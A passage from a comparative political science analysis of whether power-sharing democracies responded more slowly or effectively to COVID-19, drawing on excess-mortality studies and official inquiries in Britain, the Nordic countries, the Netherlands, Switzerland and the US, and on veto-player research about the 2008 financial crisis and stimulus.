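Consensus democracies were near both ends of the European range of excess mortality early in the pandemic. In the first half of 2020, the United Kingdom, Spain, Belgium and Italy had the highest share of excess deaths in Europe, according to LSE's *Weak government effectiveness contributed to spread of pandemic* (2020). Belgium is a consensus democracy whose institutions are close to the opposite of Britain's, with many parties, proportional elections and powerful regions. Denmark, also a consensus democracy, had the lowest excess mortality among 13 Western European countries from early 2020 until the Alpha variant spread.

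The LSE researchers point out that the four hardest-hit countries had seen the largest relative decline in government effectiveness over the previous 20 years, and had failed to reach agreement across society. Belgium shows that a country can have consensus institutions without reaching consensus. Bernauer and Vatter expect power-sharing in general to fail where politicians lack a "spirit of accommodation". Critics such as Klaus Armingeon have complained that Lijphart's scheme mixes institutions with behaviour. If it was the behaviour that saved lives, a country could not expect to gain much by copying only the institutions.

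### Arrival, trust and poverty

Denmark's low figure comes from *Patterns and drivers of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Galmiche et al., 2024), which followed the 13 countries for 30 months and adjusted for age and sex. The paper attributes much of the gap between countries to when and how widely the virus was introduced, especially in early 2020 and when Alpha emerged. The gaps were smaller from July 2021.

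The timing of the virus's arrival can have very large effects. If cases double every three days and the virus gains a foothold two weeks earlier in one country than in another, the first country will have about 25 times as many infections when both lock down on the same day, and will face a far worse epidemic. Britain also faced the more contagious Alpha variant early, since it was first identified in England, for reasons that had nothing to do with its electoral system.

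Galmiche and colleagues then correlated excess mortality with features of each country. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking countries by a feature gave the same order as ranking them by excess mortality, and −1 the reverse order.

| Feature | Correlation with excess mortality |
|---|---|
| High trust in the national government | −0.77 |
| Fast vaccination of elderly people in early 2021 | −0.76 |
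| Strict measures in 2020 only after hospital admissions had risen | +0.65 |
| Larger share of people at risk of poverty | +0.55 |

Governments that acted while admissions were low also tended to lose less economic output in 2020, though that correlation (−0.55) could be due to chance. It does not support the idea that countries had to choose between lives and the economy.

The result for trust seems at odds with the earlier finding that countries with more trust between people closed schools later. But a high-trust country could act late and still have few deaths if people kept their distance without an order and readily accepted vaccination. The two studies also measured different kinds of trust, one in other people and the other in the government, which may explain some of the difference.

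With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the one for poverty barely does. Thirteen countries are also too few to separate the influences of wealth, poverty, trust and vaccination speed, because rich countries with little poverty often have trusted governments that can vaccinate quickly. A wider OECD analysis, covering its member countries to the end of 2021, found that better access to health care, higher vaccination rates and some measures of trust were associated with better outcomes, even after controlling for basic demographic and economic differences.

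These rival explanations matter for judging consensus democracy because the Nordic countries and the Netherlands combine power-sharing with fairly equal incomes and high trust. They would probably have had lower mortality than Britain and the United States even if coalition government had no effect.

### Islands and the limits of controls

*Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, a 2026 preprint, shows how much the association between democracy and excess mortality can shrink after accounting for other differences. It compares age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 with a liberal democracy score from 0 to 1 across 170 jurisdictions. It analyses islands, including Britain, Ireland and Australia, separately. For 163 jurisdictions, it could also control for income per head, population and a rating of epidemic preparedness.

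The analysis uses the cube root of the death rate, which keeps extreme cases from dominating but makes the coefficients hard to read. The table therefore converts them into the number of excess deaths per 100,000 people to expect in a place that scores 0.1 higher on democracy than an otherwise similar place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000.

| Jurisdictions | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
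| All | 75 | 87 |
| Islands | 61 | 66 |
| Elsewhere | 81 | 97 (not significant) |

On islands, most of the association remained after adding the controls. Elsewhere about 85% of it disappeared, so the advantage of democracies with land borders mostly reflected their greater wealth and preparedness. This difference between islands and other places persisted after leaving out any single jurisdiction and after controlling for world region. A capable government can control who enters an island, an option that Switzerland and the Netherlands hardly have. But the island estimate with controls rests on only 29 cases, and Britain's record in the first half of 2020 shows that being an island did not guarantee a low death rate.

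These figures suggest that an unadjusted comparison of Nordic coalitions with Britain and the United States would exaggerate the effect of institutions. Like the earlier comparisons of speed between democracies and autocracies, they do not directly test consensus democracy.

The preprint also supports the suspicion about poverty. Outside the islands, a country scoring 10 points higher on the Gini index of income inequality, which runs from 0 to 100, would have about 37% more excess deaths. Its growth in income per head in 2020 would be 2.4 percentage points lower. Democracy had no significant relationship with growth in either year.

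Controlling for everything would be a mistake, however. The researchers deliberately left corruption out of their models of democracy because democracy may save lives partly by reducing corruption, and holding corruption constant would hide that benefit. Similarly, if decades of power-sharing helped to create trust and more equal incomes, controlling for them would understate the effect of consensus democracy. But if trust and equality came first and made power-sharing possible, not controlling for them would overstate it. Pandemic data cannot show which came first, because all three were in place long before 2020.

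### History and leaders

Some of the difference may go back more than a century. In *Path Dependence in Crisis*, Trein (2025) measured how authoritarian each country's government was and how strong its civil society was between 1849 and 1939, when most modern public services took shape. Countries with a more authoritarian past tended to have lower excess mortality, while those with a historically stronger civil society tended to have higher excess mortality. Trein argues that people learn from earlier generations what the state may demand of them, so citizens of countries with an authoritarian past comply more readily with restrictions.

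The analysis of deaths covers 30 countries and cannot establish causes, as Trein acknowledges. The two historical measures are too closely related to go into the same model. This history also does not divide countries neatly into consensus and majoritarian, since Switzerland, Britain and the United States all had elected governments throughout the period.

Trein's controls also provide a check on the claim about federations. He measured excess mortality as a percentage of expected deaths, so a larger population does not inflate it. Each additional point on his federalism scale multiplied predicted excess mortality by 1.21 in one model and 1.13 in the other. Both effects are far smaller than the sevenfold difference in Shafi and Mallinson's totals, and Trein does not list federalism among his findings. Government effectiveness, by contrast, was clearly associated with lower mortality.

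Countries also differed in who governed them. Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) followed 42 countries week by week in 2020 and found that excess mortality was 8 percentage points higher under populist governments. They argue that these governments took weaker measures and discouraged citizens from protecting themselves. Institutions could still matter, because a populist leader who needs coalition partners has less freedom to ignore scientific advice than one who governs alone. But proportional elections also make it easier for populist parties to enter parliament and join coalitions, so the net effect could be to raise or lower deaths.

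With a few dozen countries and so many possible explanations, some will fit the data by chance. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* lists several that newspapers offered early in the pandemic, including previous experience of epidemics, women leaders, polarisation and weak health systems. Each is plausible and related to some of the others.

### How much of the effect survives

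These studies offer little support for the claim that power-sharing leads to more deaths. The only unfavorable result for power-sharing concerns regional authority and seems to be largely due to population size. Horizontal power-sharing was associated with fewer deaths, and the number of parties made no measurable difference. But the advantage for consensus democracies could shrink a great deal after fully controlling for trust, poverty, administrative capacity and when the virus arrived, so it is plausible that the benefit is small or zero.

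Extreme concentration of power did not help either. The seven jurisdictions that the island preprint classes as personalist autocracies, where one ruler outweighs all institutions, averaged 229 excess deaths per 100,000, against 160 elsewhere. The gap was smaller and no longer significant in a comparison with non-island jurisdictions only. These figures give no reason to believe that removing checks on a leader saves lives by itself.

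None of these regressions can show whether a coalition was slow. Excess mortality reflects every decision made over one or two years, along with luck, the health of the population and what people did without being ordered to. Britain was among the hardest-hit countries in Europe in the spring of 2020, and in December it became the first Western country to begin mass vaccination with a fully tested vaccine. Its total for the whole pandemic combines a poor start with a fast rollout, and does not explain how the same cabinet produced both.

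## What official inquiries found about COVID-19 decisions

Unlike national death totals, official inquiries can often show why a government acted when it did, because their members read internal records and question the ministers and advisers involved. The table gives the dates in 2020 on which eight governments announced their first measures, excluding powers to isolate individual patients.

| Country and government | First confirmed case | First binding national measure | School closure | Lockdown |
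|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, four-party council | 25 February | 28 February, ban on events over 1,000 people | 13 March | 16 March |
| Netherlands, four-party coalition | 27 February | 12 March, ban on gatherings over 100 | 15 March | 15 March for restaurants and bars, wider on 23 March |
| Denmark, one-party minority | 27 February | 11 March, schools and public workplaces | 11 March | 11 March, shops and restaurants on 17 March |
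| Norway, three-party minority | 26 February | By 11 March, ban on events over 500 | 12 March | 12 March |
| Sweden, two-party minority | 31 January | 11 March, ban on gatherings over 500 | Under-16s never; remote teaching advised for older pupils on 17 March | None |
| Finland, five-party coalition | 29 January | 16 March, schools and gatherings | 16 March | 16 March |
| UK, one-party majority | 31 January | 20 March, pubs and restaurants | 18 March | 23 March |
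| US, president and divided Congress | 20 January | 31 January, entry ban on most foreigners who had been in China | State by state from 12 March | State by state from 19 March |

The six governments that closed schools nationwide announced the closures within a week of one another. Denmark announced first and Britain last, although Britain's government was the only one of the six in which a single party held a majority. The date of the first case is a poor starting point for measuring delay. Finland's first patient was a tourist from Wuhan, and no outbreak followed, whereas large numbers of returning skiers brought the virus to Denmark and Norway around the end of February.

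### Britain's lost month

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, in November 2025. It covers the decisions of the British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In her statement on the report, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late". Scientific advisers in each nation learned early on that China had many more serious cases than it reported and that the virus had left the country. In her view, the governments should then have sped up but did not, and she called February 2020 "a lost month".

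All four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says they failed to recognise the danger partly because Britain tested too few people to see how far the virus had spread. The health department also gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. Scientific advice caused some of the delay. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Hallett, the inquiry's chair, found that government scientists underestimated the speed of the spread and at first advised against restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, rejects much of the report but agrees on this point, saying that experts "advised us to do almost nothing".

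*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) records that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, first met on 22 January. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously thought. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The delay therefore divides roughly into seven weeks to recognise the scale of the outbreak, ten days to decide on a lockdown, and three days to give the rules legal force.

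Power-sharing did not cause this delay. Boris Johnson had a large majority and no coalition partner, and the Inquiry found that he and his advisers often sidelined even his own cabinet. The devolved governments had their own health powers, so in principle any of them could have acted first. Shvetsova and colleagues expect this safeguard when there are several authorities. But the Inquiry found that the devolved governments relied too much on the UK government to lead. All four governments drew on much the same scientific advice and the same inadequate testing, so they did not have fully separate sources of warning.

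### What one week would have changed

Hallett's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure comes from epidemiologists at Imperial College London. Their model, described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), divides the people in each of seven English regions by age and by whether they are uninfected, infected but not yet infectious, infectious or recovered. It tracks care homes and hospital patients separately, and the transmission rate can change on the dates of the main policy announcements.

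The researchers chose the rates that best reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood. They estimated that each infected person initially infected 2.8 others on average, falling to 0.68 by the middle of the lockdown. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier and a week later.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
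|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | |
| 30 March | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

So even if the model is right, the number of avoidable deaths could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a second model, in which both voluntary social distancing and the lockdown start a week earlier. It estimates that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

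Both calculations assume that people would have stayed at home just as readily a week earlier, when fewer had died and the news was less frightening. Knock and colleagues infer the effect of a lockdown from what people did after 23 March. If fewer people had complied with an earlier order, it would have saved fewer lives than estimated. The count of deaths also stops on 1 July. Fewer infections in spring would have left more people susceptible in autumn, and the researchers warn that the second wave could have been larger unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. The Inquiry does not suggest that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic by 23,000.

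Some critics reject the estimate altogether. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by little more than 3% on average. That average compares compulsory rules with milder policies, so it measures the added effect of compulsion, not the effect of people cutting their contacts a week sooner, whether under orders or on advice. The article also cites a study that found no lower excess mortality in countries that acted earlier, which is a more direct challenge. But when comparing countries, it is easy to confuse the effect of early action with the effect of the virus arriving late.

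Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complain that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about presentation, since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives the 23,000 figure without its range. Because infections were multiplying quickly, it is much more certain that lives could have been saved than how many.

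Hallett, who does not recommend lockdowns, argues that a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come earlier. On this view, Britain lost both lives and liberty because ministers were slow to recognise the danger, and by the time they did, milder measures were no longer enough.

### Four governments in the autumn of 2020

The second wave is a better test of institutions than the first because every government had been warned by then. Knock and colleagues estimate that by mid-August the average infected person was infecting more than one other person in every region of England. Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable". The UK's four governments faced the same virus with similar scientific advice but made decisions in different ways.

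| Government | How it decided | What it did | Inquiry's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | One party; cabinet often sidelined | Limit of six people from 14 September, local tiers from 14 October, lockdown on 5 November | Weak measures, and a lockdown that earlier action might have shortened or avoided |
| Wales | Full cabinet, mostly by consensus | Two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, 18 days after advice to tighten the rules | Too late |
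| Scotland | Small group around the first minister | Strict local measures, introduced quickly | Slower growth in cases and no nationwide autumn lockdown |
| Northern Ireland | Compulsory coalition of unionists and nationalists | Four-week "circuit breaker" on 16 October, against advice for six weeks | Chaotic and politically divided |

On 21 September, SAGE recommended a circuit breaker, a short lockdown planned in advance to bring cases down. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not order a lockdown until 31 October, and it was longer than a circuit breaker. According to the BBC's account of the report, he repeatedly changed his mind. Knock and colleagues found that neither the six-person limit on gatherings nor the tiers were enough to make the epidemic shrink across England. Johnson did not need a coalition partner's consent, but this did not make him decide sooner.

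The most direct official finding that sharing power damaged a crisis response concerns Northern Ireland. Its unionist and nationalist parties must govern together, and each side can block certain decisions. Hallett concluded that these arrangements weakened the government's ability to respond. Ministers extended the circuit-breaker restrictions by one week, let them lapse for a week, then reimposed them for two weeks. Cases rose by 25% during the week without them. The health department ran the response largely on its own and at times saw the governing committee as an obstacle. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) reported that relations between the two leaders were so poor that they stopped giving joint press conferences for ten weeks.

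This is strong evidence about power-sharing designed to end an armed conflict between communities that still distrust each other, but weaker evidence about ordinary coalitions, whose members choose one another and can leave. How much the October delay harmed health is also uncertain. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of both parts of Ireland, finds that starting most lockdowns a week or two earlier would have cut hospital admissions substantially over the next 50 days, but it could not establish a benefit from starting the second one a week earlier.

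The records of the other three governments do not support a simple rule either. Wales's consensual cabinet was late and Scotland's small group was quick, which fits the claim about power-sharing, but England's small group was slower than both. In December all four governments continued with plans to relax the rules for Christmas while the more contagious Alpha variant spread. Hallett recommends clearer structures for emergency decisions, more outside experts in SAGE, and more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, but not a narrower circle of decision-makers.

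### Denmark and Norway closed first

Denmark looks like the reverse of Britain. Mette Frederiksen's Social Democrats held only 48 of the 179 seats in parliament, yet on 11 March she announced that schools and most public workplaces would close, when the country had about 500 confirmed cases and no deaths. The next day, every party in parliament voted for the powers she needed.

Parliament later appointed a group of experts, led by the political scientist Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, to examine the government's decisions that spring. In its January 2021 report, the group found that the prime minister and her office had controlled the process very tightly. The national health authority had not recommended such a broad closure, although Frederiksen's announcement gave the impression that officials had. She and her advisers had decided to act as a precaution before the evidence was available.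 The group also criticised the government for paying so little attention to the legal basis.

Danish ministers recognised the danger early because they overrode cautious advisers, while British ministers followed theirs. In a less serious epidemic, Denmark's leaders might well have been blamed for panicking. The report doesn't settle whether the closure prevented more harm than a milder one would have.

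Denmark is only partly a success for consensus democracy, because by Tsebelis's count its one-party cabinet was a single veto player, like the British one. But the case shows that a country with proportional elections and many parties can produce a leader able to act within days, and that opposition parties with the votes to stop her may choose not to.

Norway's three-party coalition moved only a day later. The country's Corona Commission, led by the doctor Stener Kvinnsland, reported in April 2021 that the authorities had handled the pandemic well on the whole, but it found a legal fault in the lockdown decision of 12 March. The Directorate of Health, a government agency, had formally made the decision, although the constitution required the full cabinet, meeting with the king, to make a decision of that importance. The fastest large coalition response in the Nordic countries therefore bypassed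 the body in which the coalition partners formally decide together. Ministers knew of the plan and supported it, and nothing in the commission's findings suggests that a cabinet meeting would have delayed the lockdown by more than hours.

Kvinnsland's commission was more critical of Norway's preparation. The government had known for years that a pandemic was among the most likely national disasters, but it still lacked protective equipment when one arrived. In the autumn it had no proper plan for infections brought in by travellers. This fits poorly with Andersson and Lindvall's argument that parties sharing power find it easier to invest for the future. Finland, which had kept large emergency stockpiles since the Cold War, fits the argument better. In its second report, in 2022, the commission added that Norwegian ministers had brought too many decisions to cabinet, including minor ones,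 and then had to settle them in a hurry.

### Sweden's strategy and its review

Sweden's government, a minority coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, chose a different response. It aimed to slow the virus enough for hospitals to cope and to protect the old, mainly through advice that people would follow voluntarily for a long time. The Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist Anders Tegnell became the public face of the policy, recommended working from home and keeping a distance. Schools for children under 16 stayed open. The government also set some binding rules, limiting public gatherings to 50 people in late March and banning care home visits from 1 April.

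The Swedish government appointed a Corona Commission in June 2020, chaired by the former senior judge Mats Melin. In its first report, that December, the commission attributed much of the death toll among the elderly to long-standing weaknesses in their care. Municipalities ran the care homes but could not employ doctors, who worked for the regions. In its second report, the commission found that the early measures were too few and too late to limit the spread of the virus.

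In their final report of February 2022, the commissioners thought it was largely right to rely on voluntary measures, which left people more of their freedom than in many other countries. But they thought the government should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020. It should have told people returning from ski holidays in affected areas to stay at home for at least a week, and temporarily closed places such as shopping centres and restaurants.

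The commission traced the late start mainly to ministers who relied too heavily on one agency's judgement and did not take the lead. Swedish agencies are unusually independent, and ministers may not tell them how to decide individual cases, but the government could have sought other advice and made its own general decisions. Neither coalition party was holding back the other. Dividing authority among levels of government did slow the response on testing, because the state and the 21 regions did not agree until June on who was responsible for large-scale testing and who would pay for it.

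Governments widely relied on experts. For *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis*, Jensen, Lynggaard and Kluth asked specialists on each country how policymaking had changed. They reported that experts' involvement grew more than any other group's, while governments' involvement grew only slightly. Relying on experts could speed up decisions when the advisers were alarmed. When they were not, as in majoritarian Britain and consensus Sweden early in 2020, it left ministers waiting for them to raise the alarm.

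### The United States: one faulty test and fifty governors

The United States made its first binding decision on 31 January, earlier than any of the European countries, when President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. But the federal government then lost most of February, as Britain did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent out test kits with a faulty component early that month, and regulators did not let other laboratories freely use their own tests until 29 February. Health officials could not see the virus spreading because the country had relied on a single agency for tests, and when that agency failed, the rules kept others from filling the gap.

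Congress investigated the response several times, and its findings mostly split along party lines. In 2022, a House subcommittee under Democratic control concluded that the White House had interfered with the CDC. After Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned on 25 February 2020 that the virus would spread in American communities, the White House kept the agency from holding its own public briefings for about three months. In December 2024, a House subcommittee under Republican control praised the travel bans and the vaccine programme but condemned school closures and lockdowns as more harmful than useful. Each report was a majority's account of its opponents' mistakes, and both deserve less weight than those of the Nordic commissions, whose members were mostly outside experts. The Government Accountability Office, the non-partisan auditor of Congress, found persistent faults in how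 the federal health department led and coordinated emergencies, and in 2022 it added the department's emergency role to its list of high-risk programmes.

State governments ordered the lockdowns. California told its residents to stay at home on 19 March, and more than 40 states had done the same by early April. Governors also bid against each other for ventilators and masks, with little federal coordination. On 13 April Trump claimed total authority over when to reopen the economy, then three days later left the decision to the governors. The states' independence let many of them act without the president, but they still lacked a working national supply system.

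Congress behaved much as the European statistics would suggest. The Democratic House and the Republican Senate could each block any relief bill. In March they passed one worth about 2.2 trillion dollars roughly a week after it was introduced, and no senator voted against it. The House passed a further package in May, but the Senate's leaders wanted a much smaller one. Extra unemployment benefits ran out at the end of July, and the next large bill did not become law until 27 December. Congress had acted quickly while both parties were frightened, and it slowed down once their aims diverged, even though its members were the same.

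### Slow Dutch coordination

The Dutch record is the first of two that support the claim. The country's decisions in March 2020 were not especially slow. A transcript published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, describes a ministerial crisis committee alongside informal meetings in the prime minister's office and, on Sundays, at his official residence. NL Times (2026) reported that an official told the parliamentary inquiry ministers had needed those informal meetings. In EenVandaag's *Heeft Tweede Kamer goed gefunctioneerd tijdens de pandemie?* (2026), members of parliament remembered some decisions as extremely fast, and several criticised the lower house's own performance. The four coalition parties could evidently act through a small group.

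The Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates disasters, found problems first in recognising the threat and later in delivering the response. In the first part of its review, published in February 2022, it found that officials had expected in February 2020 to contain a few small outbreaks and had not planned for the possibility that they were wrong. They then concentrated on keeping intensive care units from overflowing, while nursing homes received too little attention. The health minister had few powers over a care system made up of independent hospitals, care homes, insurers and 25 regional health services. The board recommended giving the minister authority to direct the system in a crisis.

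Dutch intensive care was close to its limit. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, told the inquiry that the country had only just avoided a collapse of hospital care, partly because German hospitals took Dutch patients (NL Times, *Former PM Rutte*, 2026).

From June 2020 onwards, sharing power slowed decisions too. The emergency structures of the spring had ended, and ministers again had to consult parliament, local health authorities and mayors. DutchNews.nl's *Experts* quotes the crisis consultant Gert-Jan Ludden, who called the result "a spaghetti of endless deliberation and co-ordination". He suggested having a single parliamentary committee check the cabinet periodically, since the health minister sometimes spent 20 hours a week in debates. Richard Janssen, a professor of healthcare organisation, blamed the "polder model", the Dutch habit of seeking agreement among all the organisations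 concerned. These are two outsiders' opinions, given during the crisis, but some dates support them. The government sent parliament its temporary COVID-19 act in July, and a general duty to wear masks indoors began only when the act came into force in December.

Some delays had other causes. The government's expert panel had doubted for months that masks were useful. In January 2021 the Netherlands became the last country in the European Union to begin vaccinating, mainly because officials had prepared for a vaccine that family doctors could store in an ordinary refrigerator, but the first one to arrive had to be kept extremely cold.

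The parliamentary inquiry may distinguish these causes better. Its public hearings began at the end of May 2026, and the Tweede Kamer expects the final report in the first quarter of 2027. So far the witnesses have complained more about too few participants than too many. Jan Kluytmans, a microbiologist on the expert panel, said that ministers had given its advice too much weight (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Rutte had called that advice "sacred". In his second hearing, Rutte said the cabinet should have reflected more often on whether it was making the right choices (Skipr, *Rutte bij coronaverhoor*, 2026). He proposed that in a future crisis the people most involved should meet every six to eight weeks to discuss the deeper choices behind the daily problems. Darroch's *Rutte* (2026) reports that he still defended the curfew of early 2021 as "unavoidable", although the chair of the regional safety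 boards that had to enforce it questioned whether it worked.

Jensen and colleagues' survey makes it harder to blame conflict between parties. The Netherlands was in the group of countries where conflict between government and opposition parties stayed highest and changed least from normal, while Britain was in the group with the least conflict. The specialists surveyed rated the overall effectiveness of both countries' responses below that of most of affluent Western Europe. Party conflict may have slowed the Dutch response, but having less of it did not help Britain much.

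### The Swiss cantons in the second wave

Switzerland responded quickly in spring 2020. It banned large events three days after its first confirmed case, and closed restaurants four days before Britain did and shops a week before. In June the Federal Council ended the extraordinary situation and handed the lead back to the cantons. From 1 October it again allowed events with more than 1,000 people if a canton approved them.

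Confirmed cases in Switzerland rose from a few hundred a day at the end of September 2020 to more than 8,000 a day by the end of October. The Federal Council required masks in indoor public places nationwide on 18 October. Ten days later it closed nightclubs, banned events with more than 50 people and told restaurants to close at 11 pm. Geneva and other French-speaking cantons, where hospitals were filling fastest, closed their restaurants early in November, but many German-speaking cantons did not. Most of the Swiss who died of COVID-19 in 2020 died after September.

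Evaluators working for the Federal Office of Public Health judged in 2022 that the federal and cantonal governments had mostly responded appropriately and in time, except in the run-up to the second wave. The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the work of the Federal Council, reviewed the same period and found that the two levels of government had been unsure who was responsible for what. Both also found that the authorities had done too little during the summer to prepare for a second wave.

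This is the best case for the claim that sharing power delays a crisis response, but vetoes do not explain the delay. Any canton could have closed its restaurants without asking the others. The Federal Council could have imposed national rules after merely consulting the cantons, and in late October it did. But each level could reasonably expect the other to act first. Closing businesses was unpopular, and a canton that did so had to help pay for their losses, while the joint federal and cantonal fund for firms in hardship did not start until December. A canton that waited might see the federal government make the decision and pay more of the bill. This resembles Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition more than Tsebelis's account, in which adding veto players shrinks the set of changes they can all accept. Deciding in advance who pays, or at what number of cases the national government takes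 over, would address the problem without removing anybody's powers.

The seven federal ministers deserve some criticism for the episode, but the division of labour between them and the cantons deserves more. The ministers had the authority to act throughout the autumn. England's single-party government also had that authority, and it announced its lockdown three days after the Swiss measures of late October. The Federal Council did not close restaurants nationwide until 18 December, six months after it had handed the lead back to the cantons.

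## The 2008 financial crisis: bank rescues and stimulus compared

A large bank can lose its funding within days, so ministers often have to agree on a rescue over a weekend, before markets reopen. The central bank can lend without asking parliament, but a government that wants to buy a bank's shares or guarantee its debts usually needs money that only parliament can grant, so veto players can delay the rescue. Political scientists had looked for such delays in earlier financial crises, and several found them.

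### Too few veto players and too many

In 1997 and 1998 a currency crisis spread through Southeast Asia, and investment fell much further in some countries than in others. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, explained the difference by counting veto players. Thailand had at least six, because its prime minister depended on a coalition of that many parties. The Philippines had three, the president and the two chambers of Congress. Malaysia and Indonesia each had one. The Philippines had the mildest fall in investment, Thailand and Malaysia fared much worse, and Indonesia's economy collapsed.

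MacIntyre argues that a government with many veto players may be unable to change a failing policy in time, while a government with only one can change policy overnight, so investors cannot rely on its promises. The risk to investors should then be lowest with an intermediate number of veto players, which gives a U-shaped curve.

Thailand illustrates the first risk. Its coalition parties hardly differed in ideology, but each wanted public projects for its own supporters, so any of them could gain by objecting to whatever was proposed. Early in 1997 the finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, won a first round of spending cuts. Further cuts threatened road and building projects that the parties wanted, and the dispute helped force him from office. In March the government ordered ten weak finance companies to raise new capital within 60 days, but senior politicians with interests in some of those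 companies used their places in the coalition to stop it from enforcing the order. The currency collapsed on 2 July.

Four countries are thin evidence, as MacIntyre admits. He argues that their starting positions cannot explain the pattern, since *Euromoney* magazine rated the Philippines the least creditworthy of the four in 1996. But his figures also show that the Philippines was the only one with both enough reserves to cover its short-term foreign debt and private credit below 100% of annual output. Indonesia was a dictatorship, and MacIntyre likens Malaysia's system to Britain's without the changes of government. British ministers who break their promises can lose the next election, so the warning about erratic policy applies less to Britain than the warning about paralysis does to coalitions. A later statistical test on a larger group of emerging economies found the U-shape, with banking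 crises reducing output more where veto players were either few or many.

Andersson and Lindvall cite a 2009 study by Kyung Joon Han of speculative attacks, in which investors sell a currency because they expect the government to abandon its fixed exchange rate. Han found that developed countries with many veto players more often failed to defend their currencies, and argues that this is because a successful defence takes prompt and consistent action.

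The European currency crisis of 1992 fits this pattern poorly. On 16 September, Britain's one-party government announced two interest rate increases, then gave up its fixed exchange rate the same evening. Sweden's minority coalition agreed two packages of budget measures with the opposition before the end of the month and kept its fixed exchange rate until 19 November. Giving up the fixed exchange rate let Britain cut interest rates and recover, so a failed defence is not always a bad outcome.

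Research on developing countries raises the same doubt about what counts as a good response. *Government Policy Responses to Financial Crises* (Ha and Kang 2015) covers 98 of these countries between 1976 and 2004. Governments in a financial crisis generally raised interest rates and cut their budgets, but they did so much less where veto players were numerous and strong. Left-wing governments and those facing an election also tightened less. Andersson and Lindvall read the result as a failure to respond. But tightening deepens a recession even if it reassures lenders, so tightening less may have been the better policy in some of these countries.

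One study clearly supports the opposite conclusion on quality. Keefer (2001), in *Banking crises and the effect of political checks and balances*, found that governments with more veto players transferred less public money to the financial sector. They were also less likely to practise forbearance, letting an insolvent bank stay open in the hope that it will recover. Keefer argues that a banker who wants a favour has to win over every veto player, though this protection weakens as the amount at stake grows. Spending less on banks need not slow the recovery. O'Keeffe and Terzi (2015), in *The political economy of financial crisis policy*, cite research by Detragiache and Ho in which crisis policies that were bad for public finances were also associated with lower growth and a later recovery.

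### One-party governments and the stimulus of 2008 and 2009

To support demand during the recession, most rich countries cut taxes or raised spending, but by very different amounts. Armingeon (2012), in *The Politics of Fiscal Responses to the Crisis of 2008-2009*, argues that a mild expansion was the default. Going much further required quick decisions, which were unlikely where governing parties with different economic views had to negotiate. A large stimulus therefore depended on a unified government, usually of one party.

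Gunzinger and Sturm (2016), in *It's Politics, Stupid!*, estimated the size of the effect. They call a government constrained if the executive's party lacked a majority in the chambers that make law, which includes every coalition whose leading party fell short of one. About 70% of the democracies in their data were constrained. Their regressions control for public debt, the pre-crisis deficit, lost exports, government size, economic openness and whether the country was under an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. The table gives the estimated effect of being constrained, in percentage points of GDP.

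| Measure of stimulus | Countries | Effect of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| New measures that governments promised for 2008 to 2012 | 43 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Forecast rise in the deficit, before interest payments, for 2009 | 40 | −2.6 |
| Actual rise in the same deficit in 2009 | 94 | −2.7 |
| The same, democracies only | 71 | −2.4 |
| Actual rise in the total deficit in 2009 | 123 | −1.6 |
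| The same, democracies only | 88 | −1.7 (weakly significant) |

The effect is large relative to the average stimulus, which was between 2.4% and 5% of GDP. It is weakest on the only measure limited to deliberate decisions. The others also count the extra unemployment benefits and lost tax revenue that automatically raise deficits in a recession. Without the control for IMF programmes, the estimate for deliberate stimulus rises to about 1.8 points and becomes significant, so the result depends on a modelling choice on which researchers could reasonably differ.

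Gunzinger and Sturm offer three explanations that their data cannot distinguish between. Opposition parties may have blocked or shrunk the packages. Constrained governments may have tried less hard because voters would not hold them fully responsible for the economy. Or unconstrained governments may have spent too much to win re-election. A handful of cases fit the third explanation. Where an election was due, unconstrained governments ran deficits about 2.4 points larger, and constrained ones about a point smaller.

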